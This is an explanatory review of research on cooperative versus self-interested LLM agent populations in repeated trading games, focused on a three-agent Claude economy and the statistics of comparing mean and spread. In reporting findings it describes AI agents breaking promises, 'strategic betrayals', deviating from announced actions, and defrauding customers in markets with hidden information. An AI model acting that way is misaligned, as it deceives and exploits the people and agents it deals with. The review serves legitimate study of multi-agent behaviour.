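# Mean, spread and stability of outcomes in populations of cooperative and self-interested AI agents that trade repeatedly

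## Repeated exchange between AI agents and the terms of the comparison

In repeated exchange, the same AI agents trade with one another many times, so what an agent delivers in one trade can affect what it receives in the next. Researchers study this by building small artificial economies in which they give each agent some goods, let the agents bargain for a set number of rounds, and count what each agent holds at the end. Much of this work compares self-interested agents with cooperative agents, which look for mutual benefit.

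In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) compared versions of an economy in which three agents trade three kinds of goods for ten rounds. Each agent receives a fresh supply of one good every round, and a mixed set is worth more than a pile of one kind, so all three have a reason to trade. In one version, every agent is instructed to get as much as possible for itself. In another, every agent is instructed to seek deals that help both sides. The agents seeking mutual benefit had a higher mean outcome and a smaller spread.

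A self-interested agent succeeds if it ends rich, even if its partners end poor, so one could judge a self-interested population by its most successful members. A cooperative agent seeks mutual benefit and succeeds only if its partners gain too, which suggests judging its population by the total. These two measures can rank the populations differently, because a self-interested population may contain the richest single agent and still hold less altogether. A common basis for comparison is the aggregate outcome, which is the combined resources or payoff of all agents over one complete simulation, or run. Someone who sends a single agent into such a market will also want to know how far its result could fall below the average.

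### Agents that trade for people

A language model produces text in reply to text and then stops. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps it running over time and on task. In a trading experiment, the program shows the model the state of the market, turns its reply into an offer or a delivery, and stores the history for the next round. Game theorists use the word "agent" more broadly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows their usage and counts anything that selects actions according to a strategy, including a few lines of code. A population is the set of agents that take part in the same run. Wang and colleagues used three agents, while Willis and colleagues put up to 256 in one game.

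Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to form their own economic layer, a "sandbox economy". They sort such economies by origin (designed or accidental) and by permeability, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy. They argue that without deliberate choices, the result will probably be accidental and highly permeable. In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, then spends the money on another request that matters more to its user. Because such dealings recur, an agent can learn which partners to trust, and a community can form a shared view of an agent's reliability.

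The same paper warns that selfish agents may gain at the expense of the group, that stronger agents may get better deals for their owners, and that fast automated markets can collapse suddenly, as share prices did in the "flash crash" of 2010. It makes an argument about design and reports no trading experiment, but some of the trade it describes already happens. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees, with no human intervention once the market opened. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from one office and the market lasted a week, so the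 incentives to cheat were weak.

### Social dilemmas

In the economy of Wang and colleagues, agents first negotiate non-binding promises and then all deliver at the same time. Each agent can therefore breach, or deliver less than it promised, and keep the difference. This is a social dilemma because every agent has a short-term reason not to cooperate, but if they all act on it, they end up with less than they could have had.

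The donation game is the simplest version of this exchange. Each of two agents can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Let c be 1 and b be 3. If both give, each gains 2. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither gives, both get 0. Whatever its partner does, an agent ends up with 1 more by withholding, which game theorists call "defecting". But if both withhold, each misses the 2 it would have gained had both given. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) treats the game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this conflict between individual and joint gain.

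Every gift adds b − c to the total. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that as the cost c approaches the benefit b, this surplus vanishes and a gift becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other. A population of generous agents would then have no higher total outcome than a population of misers. How much cooperative agents can gain over self-interested ones therefore depends on the game as well as on the agents.

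Repetition changes the incentives because each agent can react to what the other did before. A series of such trades between the same two agents is an exchange relationship. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. With the same payoffs and ten rounds, two tit-for-tat agents earn 20 each, while an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A purely self-interested agent therefore does better by cooperating with such a partner, at least until near the end. If it knows which round is last, it can cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth and earn 21.

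A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version used by Willis and colleagues, each player has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. With four players, each gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. If only one player free-rides, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each. Tit-for-tat is harder to apply here because a player that withholds its contribution to punish the free-rider also hurts the other two contributors.

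In a common-pool resource game, agents draw on a stock that regrows, such as a fishery or a forest. Suppose four agents share 16 units under the rules that Willis and colleagues use. If each takes 2 units per round, the remaining 8 grow back to 16 each time, and this can continue indefinitely. If one agent takes 4 while the others take 2, the stock recovers only to 13.5. If all four take 4, nothing remains to regrow. Over twenty rounds, each agent gets 40 units if all take 2 per round, but only 4 if all take 4 in the first round. An online service with limited capacity that many AI assistants use at the same time would be a digital example.

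When a resource can run out, there are other natural measures of success besides the total. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, measure survival time, the number of rounds before the stock collapses or the first agent starves. They also measure efficiency, the harvest as a share of the largest harvest the stock could sustain. A very cautious population can score well on survival but badly on efficiency.

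### How researchers make an agent self-interested or cooperative

The simplest way to make an agent cooperative or self-interested is to put an instruction in its prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. Wang and colleagues used prompt templates to produce "proself" agents, which pursue their own utility, and "prosocial" agents, which pursue reciprocal benefit. Because results could depend on the exact word used, Willis and colleagues tested four synonyms for each attitude: altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial for the first, and individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish for the second. They compared the strategies that three small models produced for each word. In every game, each word's strategies were closest to those of its synonyms, except for "collective" in the common-pool game. This is decent evidence that different words for the same attitude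 are roughly interchangeable, though only for those models and games.

Another method is to change what the agent is rewarded for in training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn reward. Agents rewarded for their own payoff became greedy, and those rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs became cooperative. In a game about dividing coins, two greedy agents earned 27.5 each per round, and two cooperative agents earned 49.9 each. When a greedy agent played a cooperative one, the greedy agent earned 50.6 and the cooperative agent earned 17.5. A variant of this method trains agents on examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a "rational" and a "moral" agent, both fine-tuned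 from OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples generated from a formula for the agent's preferences. The two formulas differ in one parameter.

Researchers can also fix the strategy in advance. Piche and colleagues wrote agents that always cooperate or always defect. These agents are useful opponents because every model under test faces identical behaviour, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) explains. Willis and colleagues combined a fixed strategy with a prompt. They had a model describe a selfish or a collective strategy in words and then translate it into code, which played the game without further calls to the model. The code can react to other agents only in ways the model wrote into it, but the simulations take little enough computation to repeat hundreds of times. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*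 (2026) builds on the same approach.

The labels differ from paper to paper. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), listed at the bottom of the table, simulates survival among agents with different moral types.

| Work | Self-interested agents | Cooperative agents | What sets the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | proself | prosocial | prompt |
| Willis and colleagues | selfish | collective | prompt, then code |
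| *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* | aggressive | cooperative | prompt, then code |
| Piche and colleagues | greedy | cooperative | training reward |
| *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* | rational | moral | training examples |
| Gupta and colleagues | selfish | altruistic | starting strategies |
| *Why Are We Moral?* | selfish | reciprocal, universal | assigned moral type |

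Terms in the same column have similar but not identical meanings. For example, a "reciprocal" agent stops helping a partner that does not help back, whereas the cooperative agents in Piche and colleagues' work kept giving to greedy ones.

An agent's instructions do not settle how it behaves. A self-interested agent may keep every promise because doing so benefits it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told all their agents to maximise their own long-term utility in a donation game where no pair met twice, so nobody could repay a gift directly. The four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) never gave anything when only the two parties to a donation knew about it. Under the same instruction, they gave in between 69% and 100% of cases when each recipient could send the whole community a message about the donor. An agent may also fail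 to follow its instruction. GPT-4o mini, a simpler chat model, gave 36% of the time without these messages, even though giving brought it no return.

Willis and colleagues also found that a strategy's label did not reliably predict its conduct. In their public goods game, populations entirely of "selfish" strategies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still achieved a good total because those strategies cooperated often. Populations of "selfish" strategies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini came close to the worst possible total. In Anthropic's office market, an instruction to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its sale price once the analysts controlled for the seller's asking price. The results of comparing self-interested and cooperative populations therefore depend on the model and the rules as well as on the instruction or training objective.

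### Three meanings of "variable outcomes"

Spread between agents is how much final outcomes differ among agents in the same run. Run-to-run variation is how much the aggregate outcome differs between runs of the same setup. Volatility is how much an outcome changes from round to round within a run. A population can be high on one of these and low on the others, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each population has three agents and two runs of three rounds.

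| Population | Run | Final outcomes of the three agents | Aggregate outcome | Group's gain in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10, 10, 10 |
| P | 2 | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Q | 1 | 5, 15, 25 | 45 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Q | 2 | 25, 5, 15 | 45 | 15, 15, 15 |
| R | 1 | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 0, 45, 0 |
| R | 2 | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 30, 0, 15 |

All three populations average 45 per run and 15 per agent. In P, agents in the same run always finish equal, but one run yields twice as much as the other. In Q, the total never changes, but the agents finish far apart. In R, the final outcomes are equal and predictable, but income swings widely during a run, which would matter to an agent that had to pay for something in a round when it received nothing. Measuring the spread of P's six final outcomes together would suggest inequality, even though agents in the same run never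 differed.

The dangers that Tomašev and colleagues describe also fall under different headings. A flash crash is a form of volatility, while better deals for the owners of stronger agents are a form of spread between agents. Run-to-run variation is harder to detect because measuring it takes many repetitions. In a simulation with language models, one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) examines how small changes in what the models read can propagate through a population this way. Training also adds variation. Piche and colleagues used a method meant to produce agents that reciprocate, but two of eight training runs with different random seeds produced greedy agents instead.

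The gossip experiment of Zhu and colleagues includes a real counterpart of population P. Agents based on the model Qwen3-235B had an average Gini coefficient of 0.05, where 0 means that all agents in a run did equally well. Their cooperation rate averaged 69% over five runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points. Because the rate must lie between 0 and 100%, an error that large suggests that some runs ended near full cooperation and others near none. Equality within a run also doesn't imply success. Without gossip, agents based on the same model had a Gini coefficient of exactly 0 because no agent ever gave and every agent earned nothing.

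## The three-agent trading experiment

Wang and colleagues built their economy to test a theory about people. In *Social Behavior as Exchange*, the sociologist George Homans (1958) proposed that interaction between people is an exchange of material goods and non-material ones, such as approval or prestige. A person's profit is the rewards they receive minus the costs they bear. Homans suggested that people change their behaviour most when they see little profit in it. He also remarked that when several people all pursue short-run profit, they often end up worse off than they need to be. Trading agents face this same social dilemma.

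Homans (1974), in *Elementary Forms of Social Behavior*, later stated the theory as general propositions. People repeat actions that have brought them rewards, especially in similar circumstances and when the reward is valuable. A reward loses value for someone who has recently had a lot of it. Someone who does not get an expected reward becomes angry and is more likely to retaliate. Wang and colleagues tested these propositions along with one more, that people weigh how much an action could bring against how likely it is to succeed.

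The theory does not assume selfishness. Homans wrote that a person's values may be altruistic, and that achieving them reinforces behaviour as any other success does. His propositions therefore do not directly predict whether self-interested or cooperative traders end up richer. Wang and colleagues added that comparison as an extension of the theory.

### How the agents trade

All agents run on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the three agents specialises in one of three resources, A, B and C. An agent begins with 5 units of every resource and receives 15 units of its own speciality at the start of each of the ten rounds. It keeps whatever it does not trade.

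Each round begins with up to three turns of public negotiation, in which agents propose, accept or reject trades. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent offers two units of A for two units of B. The agreements are not binding, but after the agents deliver, everyone sees who kept them.

Each agent also scores its "affinity" with each partner from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means strong negative feelings, for example after a betrayal, 3 is neutral, and 5 means deep trust. After every round, the language model compares promises with deliveries and updates the scores. The scores affect trade because the negotiation prompt includes an instruction to stop talking if the agent's affinity with the others is too low. Each agent also has a full record of past negotiations and deliveries, and a written summary of its beliefs, goals and plans.

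Wang and colleagues based their proself and prosocial prompt templates on social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how much weight people give to others' outcomes. The paper's appendix contains five prompts for negotiating, delivering and record-keeping, but not the wording of these two templates. The delivery prompt lists "strategic betrayals when beneficial" among the options and makes no exception for prosocial agents.

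### What a unit is worth

An agent's holdings are worth 9 points for every set of three different resources, 4 points for every pair of different resources left over, and 1 point for every remaining single unit. An agent with 10 units of A, 15 of B and 20 of C has ten full sets (90 points), five pairs of B and C (20 points) and five single units of C (5 points), for a total of 115 points.

There is a shorter way to calculate this. Let x be the smallest holding, y the middle one and z the largest. The agent has x full sets, y − x pairs and z − y single units, so its value is

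9x + 4(y − x) + (z − y) = 5x + 3y + z.

An extra unit is therefore worth 1 point if it adds to the agent's largest holding, 3 points if it adds to the middle one, and 5 points if it adds to the smallest. A specialist in A soon has a large surplus of A, so it loses 1 point by giving away a unit, while a partner who is short of A gains 3 or 5 points. This makes the transfer a donation game. Each such delivery adds 2 to 4 points to the total, and each broken promise to deliver lowers the total by the same amount unless the agents make up the trade later.

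The paper gives no benchmarks for judging its results, but two follow from the stated endowments. If nobody trades, each agent finishes with 5, 5 and 155 units, which are worth 25 + 15 + 155 = 195 points. If the agents share everything evenly, each finishes with 55 units of each resource, which are worth 55 × 9 = 495 points. The population totals are 585 and 1,485 points. The second is the highest possible total, because units are worth the most in full sets, where they average 3 points each, so an agent can finish above 495 only if another finishes below 495.

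To share evenly, each agent would have to give each partner 5 units every round and keep 5. This would earn it 30 more points per round than keeping everything.

These benchmarks depend on the starting stock, which was different in a smaller study with human participants described in the appendix. Each player in that study began with 5 units of their own resource and none of the others, so the benchmarks would be 155 points without trade and 465 with even sharing.

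### Results for the two populations

The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the others follow from the scoring rule.

| | Proself | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final value per agent | 300.3 | 343.0 |
| Standard deviation | 108.8 | 84.1 |
| Mean aggregate outcome | 901 | 1,029 |
| Share of the possible gains from trade | 35% | 49% |

The prosocial mean is 14% higher, although with only five runs per setup, some of the difference could be chance. Proself agents were much more likely to deliver less than they had promised, while most prosocial deliveries matched the agreement exactly. Some proself agents did better than prosocial ones, as one would expect if a few exploited their partners. The standard deviation is calculated from individual agents' final values, so it combines differences between agents with variation between runs.

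A proself agent one standard deviation below its population's mean has about 191 points, slightly less than the benchmark of 195 it would have had without trading. A prosocial agent one standard deviation below its own population's mean has about 259 points, so it still gained clearly from trading.

The last row shows how much of the potential value each population realised. Full sharing would add 300 points to the value an agent has without trade. On average, the proself agents gained 105 of these points and the prosocial agents 148. If the starting point from the human study also applied here, the shares would be 47% and 61%, so the prosocial agents would still realise more.

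The prosocial agents mostly kept their promises but still left half of the possible gains unrealised, probably because they promised too little. If every agent swapped one unit with each partner in every round and all of them delivered, each agent's final value would rise by 60 points over ten rounds. The prosocial mean thus corresponds to steady swaps of about two and a half units and the proself mean to about one and three quarters, whereas even sharing requires five. The prompts encouraged small trades by advising agents to begin with small exchanges, build trust gradually and risk no more than "a minimal fraction of resources" per round. Prompts that encouraged larger trades might have raised the value in both populations, and might also have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

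### How agents reacted to a breach

Before comparing the two orientations, Wang and colleagues examined whether their agents behaved as Homans' propositions predict. They measured trade by its "exchange value", the combined value of what an agent gives and receives in a transaction. The median rose from 3.83 in the cautious early rounds to 6.00 in the middle of the run and 6.50 towards the end.

In a run that the paper presents as typical, affinity and trade rose together, then fell in the last rounds as breaches became more frequent. The median of 6.50 indicates that this final drop in trade was not widespread among the Claude agents, even if the rise in breaches was.

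After a breach, the other agents traded less, and the larger the shortfall, the more they cut back. For the version published in July 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated this part of the work with two more models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, fully open-source OLMo-2 13B.

| Model | Change in trade after a small breach | After a medium breach | After a severe breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −33% | −65% | −97% |
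| GPT-4o | −5% | −6% | −20% |
| OLMo-2 13B | −14% | −14% | −47% |

Wang and colleagues regard the three models as consistent because all of them punished severe breaches most. But the punishments differed enough in size to change what a self-interested agent should do. Suppose two partners swap five units each per round, which earns each of them about 15 points. An agent that keeps its promised five units in one round saves 5 points. If its partner then trades a third less, as the Claude agents did after a small breach, the agent loses about 5 points in every later round, so it breaks even with one round left and loses with more. If the partner trades only 5% less, as the GPT-4o agents did, the agent loses less than 1 point per round and would gain from the same breach in any round from the fourth onwards.

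A purely self-interested agent that calculated well, then, would keep its word almost to the end with partners like the Claude agents. The published comparison of breaches by proself and prosocial agents does not separate early rounds from late ones, so part of the proself population's lower mean may come from agents that pursued their own interest badly. A more capable model with the same instruction might breach less often and earn more.

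It is also unclear how far the cuts in trade show anything like the anger in Homans' theory. The prompts told agents to limit trade with an unreliable partner to one or two units and to end it after repeated failures. An agent that followed these instructions would produce the pattern in the table even if a breach had no other effect on it. Homans thought aggression after a disappointment could occur the first time, without any learning, and an explicit rule for punishing partners is a poor test of that.

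The same problem affects the proposition that rewards lose value with repetition. Claude agents accepted 70% of proposals for resources they were short of and 23% for those they had in abundance, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence for the proposition. But the scoring rule makes an extra unit worth 5 points when it is scarce and 1 point when it is abundant, so an agent that was only trying to score points would behave the same way. GPT-4o agents were less selective, accepting 57% of proposals for scarce resources and 47% for abundant ones.

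### Thinking styles and recovery after betrayal

The finding about orientation is the second of three "corollaries" that Wang and colleagues add to Homans' theory. According to this reciprocity corollary, exchange guided by mutual benefit leads to a more stable and efficient distribution of resources.

The first, the stability corollary, concerns thinking style. Wang and colleagues made the agents either fully "rational", relying on analysis, or fully "experiential", relying on intuition and past experience. The rational agents' trade and affinity scores fluctuated more from round to round. According to the paper, this is because experiential agents tie each decision to earlier ones, which smooths the changes. The corollary goes beyond this result. According to it, rational individuals are more likely to achieve high benefits but also risk greater losses, while experiential ones get moderate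 and steady benefits.

The experiment measured volatility in trade and affinity, not the agents' final wealth. Two agents could have very different trading patterns and still finish with the same holdings, particularly in this economy, where goods do not spoil and an agent can make up for a missed trade in the next round. Evidence for the corollary would have to include the distribution of final values for the two thinking styles.

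To test the third corollary, resilience, Wang and colleagues continued their typical run for ten more rounds after the breaches at its end. The agents traded less at first, then gradually resumed, one at a fairly steady level and the other two with larger swings. Wang and colleagues then recruited three graduate students, each of whom traded with two AI agents that withheld everything they had promised in round 10. The students earned $10 plus a sixth of a dollar for every point. In parallel trials, a language model took the student's place. Both the students and the models kept trading after the betrayal, at levels that fluctuated but did not collapse.

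From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that an established exchange system tends towards stability because its members need one another's resources. Homans, by contrast, denied that all small groups tend towards equilibrium or have any built-in mechanism for restoring it, though he observed that they are often in equilibrium for a while.

The design made a return to trade likely. Only one agent receives new units of each resource, so an agent that needs B must trade with the B specialist or with someone who has already done so. An agent that refuses to trade earns 1 point for each new unit of its own surplus, while even a cautious swap with a partner it distrusts can earn more. Resumed trade therefore shows that the agents depended on one another, but not that they trusted one another again. If each resource had a second supplier, betrayed agents could have switched to it, and the old relationships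 might not have recovered. Three participants are also too few to say much about people in general.

### Did stable relationships create the extra value?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the prosocial agents did better because "maintaining stable exchange relationships benefits long-term value accumulation". This is plausible, since a breach reduced later trade and proself agents committed more breaches. But a delivered surplus unit adds 2 to 4 points to the total even if the two agents never meet again. Prosocial agents might therefore have outperformed proself agents even if every agent had traded with a new partner in each round, because more of the promised goods arrived.

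In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the same three agents always traded with one another, and only their orientation changed. Orientation may have affected the size and fairness of their offers as well as their honesty. One could test how much the relationship itself contributes by keeping the agents' orientation fixed and changing their partners. Some agents would trade with the same two partners throughout, while others would meet new ones each round or trade without knowing who their partners were.

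*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, a 2026 study of agents based on GPT-5.1, shows that repeated dealings can increase trade without making it honest. It concerns markets in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as in car repair. When agents dealt with each other only once, customers often stayed away. Prompts that made sellers care about others reduced dishonesty but did not lead to better prices. When agents traded over several rounds, sellers soon lowered their prices and more customers bought from them. Fraud remained widespread, however, because customers seemed to react mostly to prices.

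Ten rounds is also a short time to study the long-run value of relationships. The agents spent the first few rounds testing one another, and they always knew when the game would end because the prompt showed the current round and the total. The delivery prompt also included the line "historical observation shows higher betrayal rates near game end". It described the trades as "one-time interactions with unknown partners", although the same three agents met ten times and had a record of everything that had happened. An agent that took this description literally would have had little reason to invest in a relationship. The late breaches may therefore partly be a response to the prompt, and the experiment may understate the value of stable relationships that agents expect to continue.

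The result may also depend on what the game rewards. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play Port of Mars, a nine-round game in which five settlers trade resources and maintain shared infrastructure. Players with selfish traits in their prompts averaged 8.8 points, compared with 3.7 for players with cooperative traits. The cooperative players put about five times as much of their time into the infrastructure, which keeps the game going but earns no points directly. In Wang and colleagues' economy, by contrast, a cooperative act moves a unit to where it is worth more points, so generosity immediately raises the score.

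### Newer models and human traders

Wang and colleagues compared proself and prosocial agents using only one model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the published version, they did not repeat the comparison with GPT-4o or OLMo-2. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that version of Claude on 28 October 2025 and requests to it now fail on Anthropic's own platforms, so the experiment can no longer be repeated exactly there. A similar experiment with a current model would be possible and need not be expensive. Wang and colleagues paid about $35 per ten-round run, so five runs of each population would have cost roughly $350.

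Newer models also break promises, even without an explicitly selfish prompt. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six single-round games. The researchers assigned every player a public announcement, and the model then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 57% of scenarios, and in most of these cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The models had not made these promises themselves, and no partner could respond later, so the rate would probably be lower in a ten-round trading relationship.

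Wang and colleagues also apply their corollaries to people, which is especially doubtful for the spread of outcomes. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how trust and social networks develop, found that its agents' responses varied only one-twentieth as much as those of real populations. It concludes that such agents are useful for studying averages and main effects, but that research on differences between individuals still needs human subjects. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found something similar in a repeated social dilemma on a network. Its agents could reproduce the overall course of cooperation in human groups, but not fully how behaviour was distributed among individuals. The higher mean of the prosocial agents may therefore apply to people more readily than the standard deviations of 108.8 and 84.1, which come from three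 copies of the same model.

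## How to compare the mean and the spread of outcomes

In Wang and colleagues' study, the proself agents averaged 300.3 points (standard deviation 108.8) and the prosocial agents averaged 343.0 (standard deviation 84.1). The tests, probabilities and percentiles below are calculated from these figures and do not appear in the paper.

### Measures of spread

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It measures how many points above or below the mean an agent typically finishes. If outcomes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds of agents finish within one standard deviation of the mean.

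The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, because a gap of 100 points matters less in a rich population than in a poor one. It is 0.36 for the proself agents and 0.25 for the prosocial ones. The coefficient helps in comparing games with different scoring, but it depends on where the scale starts. Counting only the points above the 195 that an agent has without trading raises the coefficients to 1.03 and 0.57 for the same outcomes. In games where agents can lose as well as gain, the mean may be close to zero, which makes the coefficient useless.

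The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group divides its total. It is the average difference between two members' outcomes divided by twice the mean. Some formulas include each agent's zero difference from itself and others leave it out, which matters in small groups. For three agents that finish with 5, 15 and 25, the coefficient is 0.30 with the zeros and 0.44 without them. Each run needs its own coefficient because pooling the six outcomes of the invented population P would give 0.17 or 0.20, depending on the formula, instead of 0.

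A lower quantile is the value that a given share of agents fail to reach. The 10th percentile, for example, indicates what an unlucky agent can expect. It does not depend on the top of the distribution, so a few agents doing very well does not worsen a population's score. But it depends on few observations, since only one or two agents out of 15 finish below the 10th percentile.

| Measure | Question it answers | Proself | Prosocial |
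|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How far from the mean does an agent typically finish? | 108.8 | 84.1 |
| Coefficient of variation | How large is that distance relative to the mean? | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | How unequal are the outcomes? | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 10th percentile | What does an unlucky agent finish with? | 161 | 235 |

The Gini coefficients and percentiles in the table were calculated as if outcomes were normally distributed, because the paper shows individual outcomes only in a chart. Like the published standard deviations, they pool agents from different runs. The table omits volatility because it can't be calculated from final values.

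### Whether the differences could be chance

Five runs with three agents each would give 15 outcomes per condition. This number is an assumption, because Wang and colleagues do not state how many outcomes they used to calculate the standard deviations.

The standard error estimates how far a sample's mean is likely to lie from the true mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, which is 28.1 points for the proself agents and 21.7 for the prosocial agents. For the gap between two independent means, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

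standard error of the gap = √(28.1² + 21.7²) ≈ 35.5

The gap is 42.7 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it is at least about 2 standard errors. If the true means were equal, about one experiment in four would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −30 to +116 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for the prosocial agents to a large advantage.

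One can compare the spreads by dividing the larger variance (the squared standard deviation) by the smaller, which gives 108.8² / 84.1² ≈ 1.67. With 15 outcomes per condition, this ratio would have to exceed about 2.98 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the difference in spread is not significant. The test can also mislead, because it assumes normal distributions and a single agent that loses nearly everything can inflate a variance.

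The experiment therefore establishes neither a higher mean nor a smaller spread for the prosocial agents. It does not establish that the populations are equal either, because it was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. The chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and researchers often aim for 80%. For the gap in means, that requires

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (108.8² + 84.1²) / 42.7² ≈ 81

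independent observations per condition. A variance ratio of 1.67 would take about 120. With 15 observations, the power to detect the gap in means is only about 20%. Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Here the observed gap would have to be at least 73 points, so any significant result would overstate a true gap of 42.7 by 70% or more.

### Agents in the same run are not independent

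These calculations treat the 15 agents as independent, but three agents that trade with one another affect each other's outcomes. If trust grows early, all three may finish rich. If one cheats, its gain comes partly from another's loss.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar outcomes are within a run. In population P, all agents in a run finish with the same outcome, so ρ is 1 and the six agents provide only two independent observations. In population Q, the agents in a run finish far apart, and ρ is −0.5, the lowest possible value for groups of three. Because the total in each run of Q is always 45, the average is more predictable than it would be with six independent agents.

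The design effect corrects the standard error for this correlation, ρ. For groups of m agents, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The table applies this correction to the gap of 42.7 points, assuming the same correlation in both populations.

| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
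|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 61.5 | 0.7 |

With five runs per condition, the gap would have to reach about 2.3 standard errors, because a standard error estimated from so few runs is uncertain. That would require a correlation below about −0.36, meaning one agent's gain would mostly have to be another's loss. This seems unlikely, at least among the prosocial agents, in a game where a good trade benefits both sides.

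*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model remain independent after they interact. Groups of eight agents discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds, and each agent answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait than those of copies that had received the same private briefings but never talked. Agents that wrote alone for as long as the others talked showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from a long history of any kind.

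The correlations between agents in the same run were modest in that experiment, from −0.08 to 0.13. Even so, the design effect for eight agents reached 1.91, so counting each agent as an independent observation would almost double the apparent amount of evidence. Payoffs in a trading game could be more strongly correlated than questionnaire answers, either positively or negatively, because one agent receives what another gives away.

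Statisticians can also correct for grouping during analysis. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity within groups. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the uncorrected ones. Such corrections work poorly when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied tests that draw many problems from a few sources, and calculated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time for mathematics problems from ten templates, and only 53% of the time for programming tasks from two code repositories. An experiment with five runs per condition would have a similar problem.

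The simplest method is to reduce each run to one number, such as its total, its Gini coefficient or the outcome of its poorest agent, and then compare the runs. Zheng and colleagues did this with a permutation test, which counts how many ways of reassigning the runs to the two conditions would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per condition there are only 20 assignments, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. With five per condition there are 252, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. An experiment the size of Wang and colleagues' could therefore produce a significant result, but only if the two sets of runs hardly overlapped.

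The 81 observations needed for 80% power require about 27 runs per condition if agents in a run are independent, and 81 runs if they always finish with equal outcomes. At the $35 per run that Wang and colleagues paid, the comparison would cost between about $1,900 and $5,700. They said they ran few trials because model calls were expensive.

### Current guidance on error bars and repeated runs

Statisticians disagree about which error bars suit small evaluations. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the theorem are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations of pass-or-fail tests with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the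 true score only 92.5% of the time. Grouped questions caused similar problems. The alternatives they recommend for simple tests are designed for pass-or-fail scores, so they can't be applied directly to points in a trading game. But their warning matters even more for five runs than for 100 questions. At a minimum, the analyst should use the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution, which makes an interval comparing two sets of five runs 18% wider.

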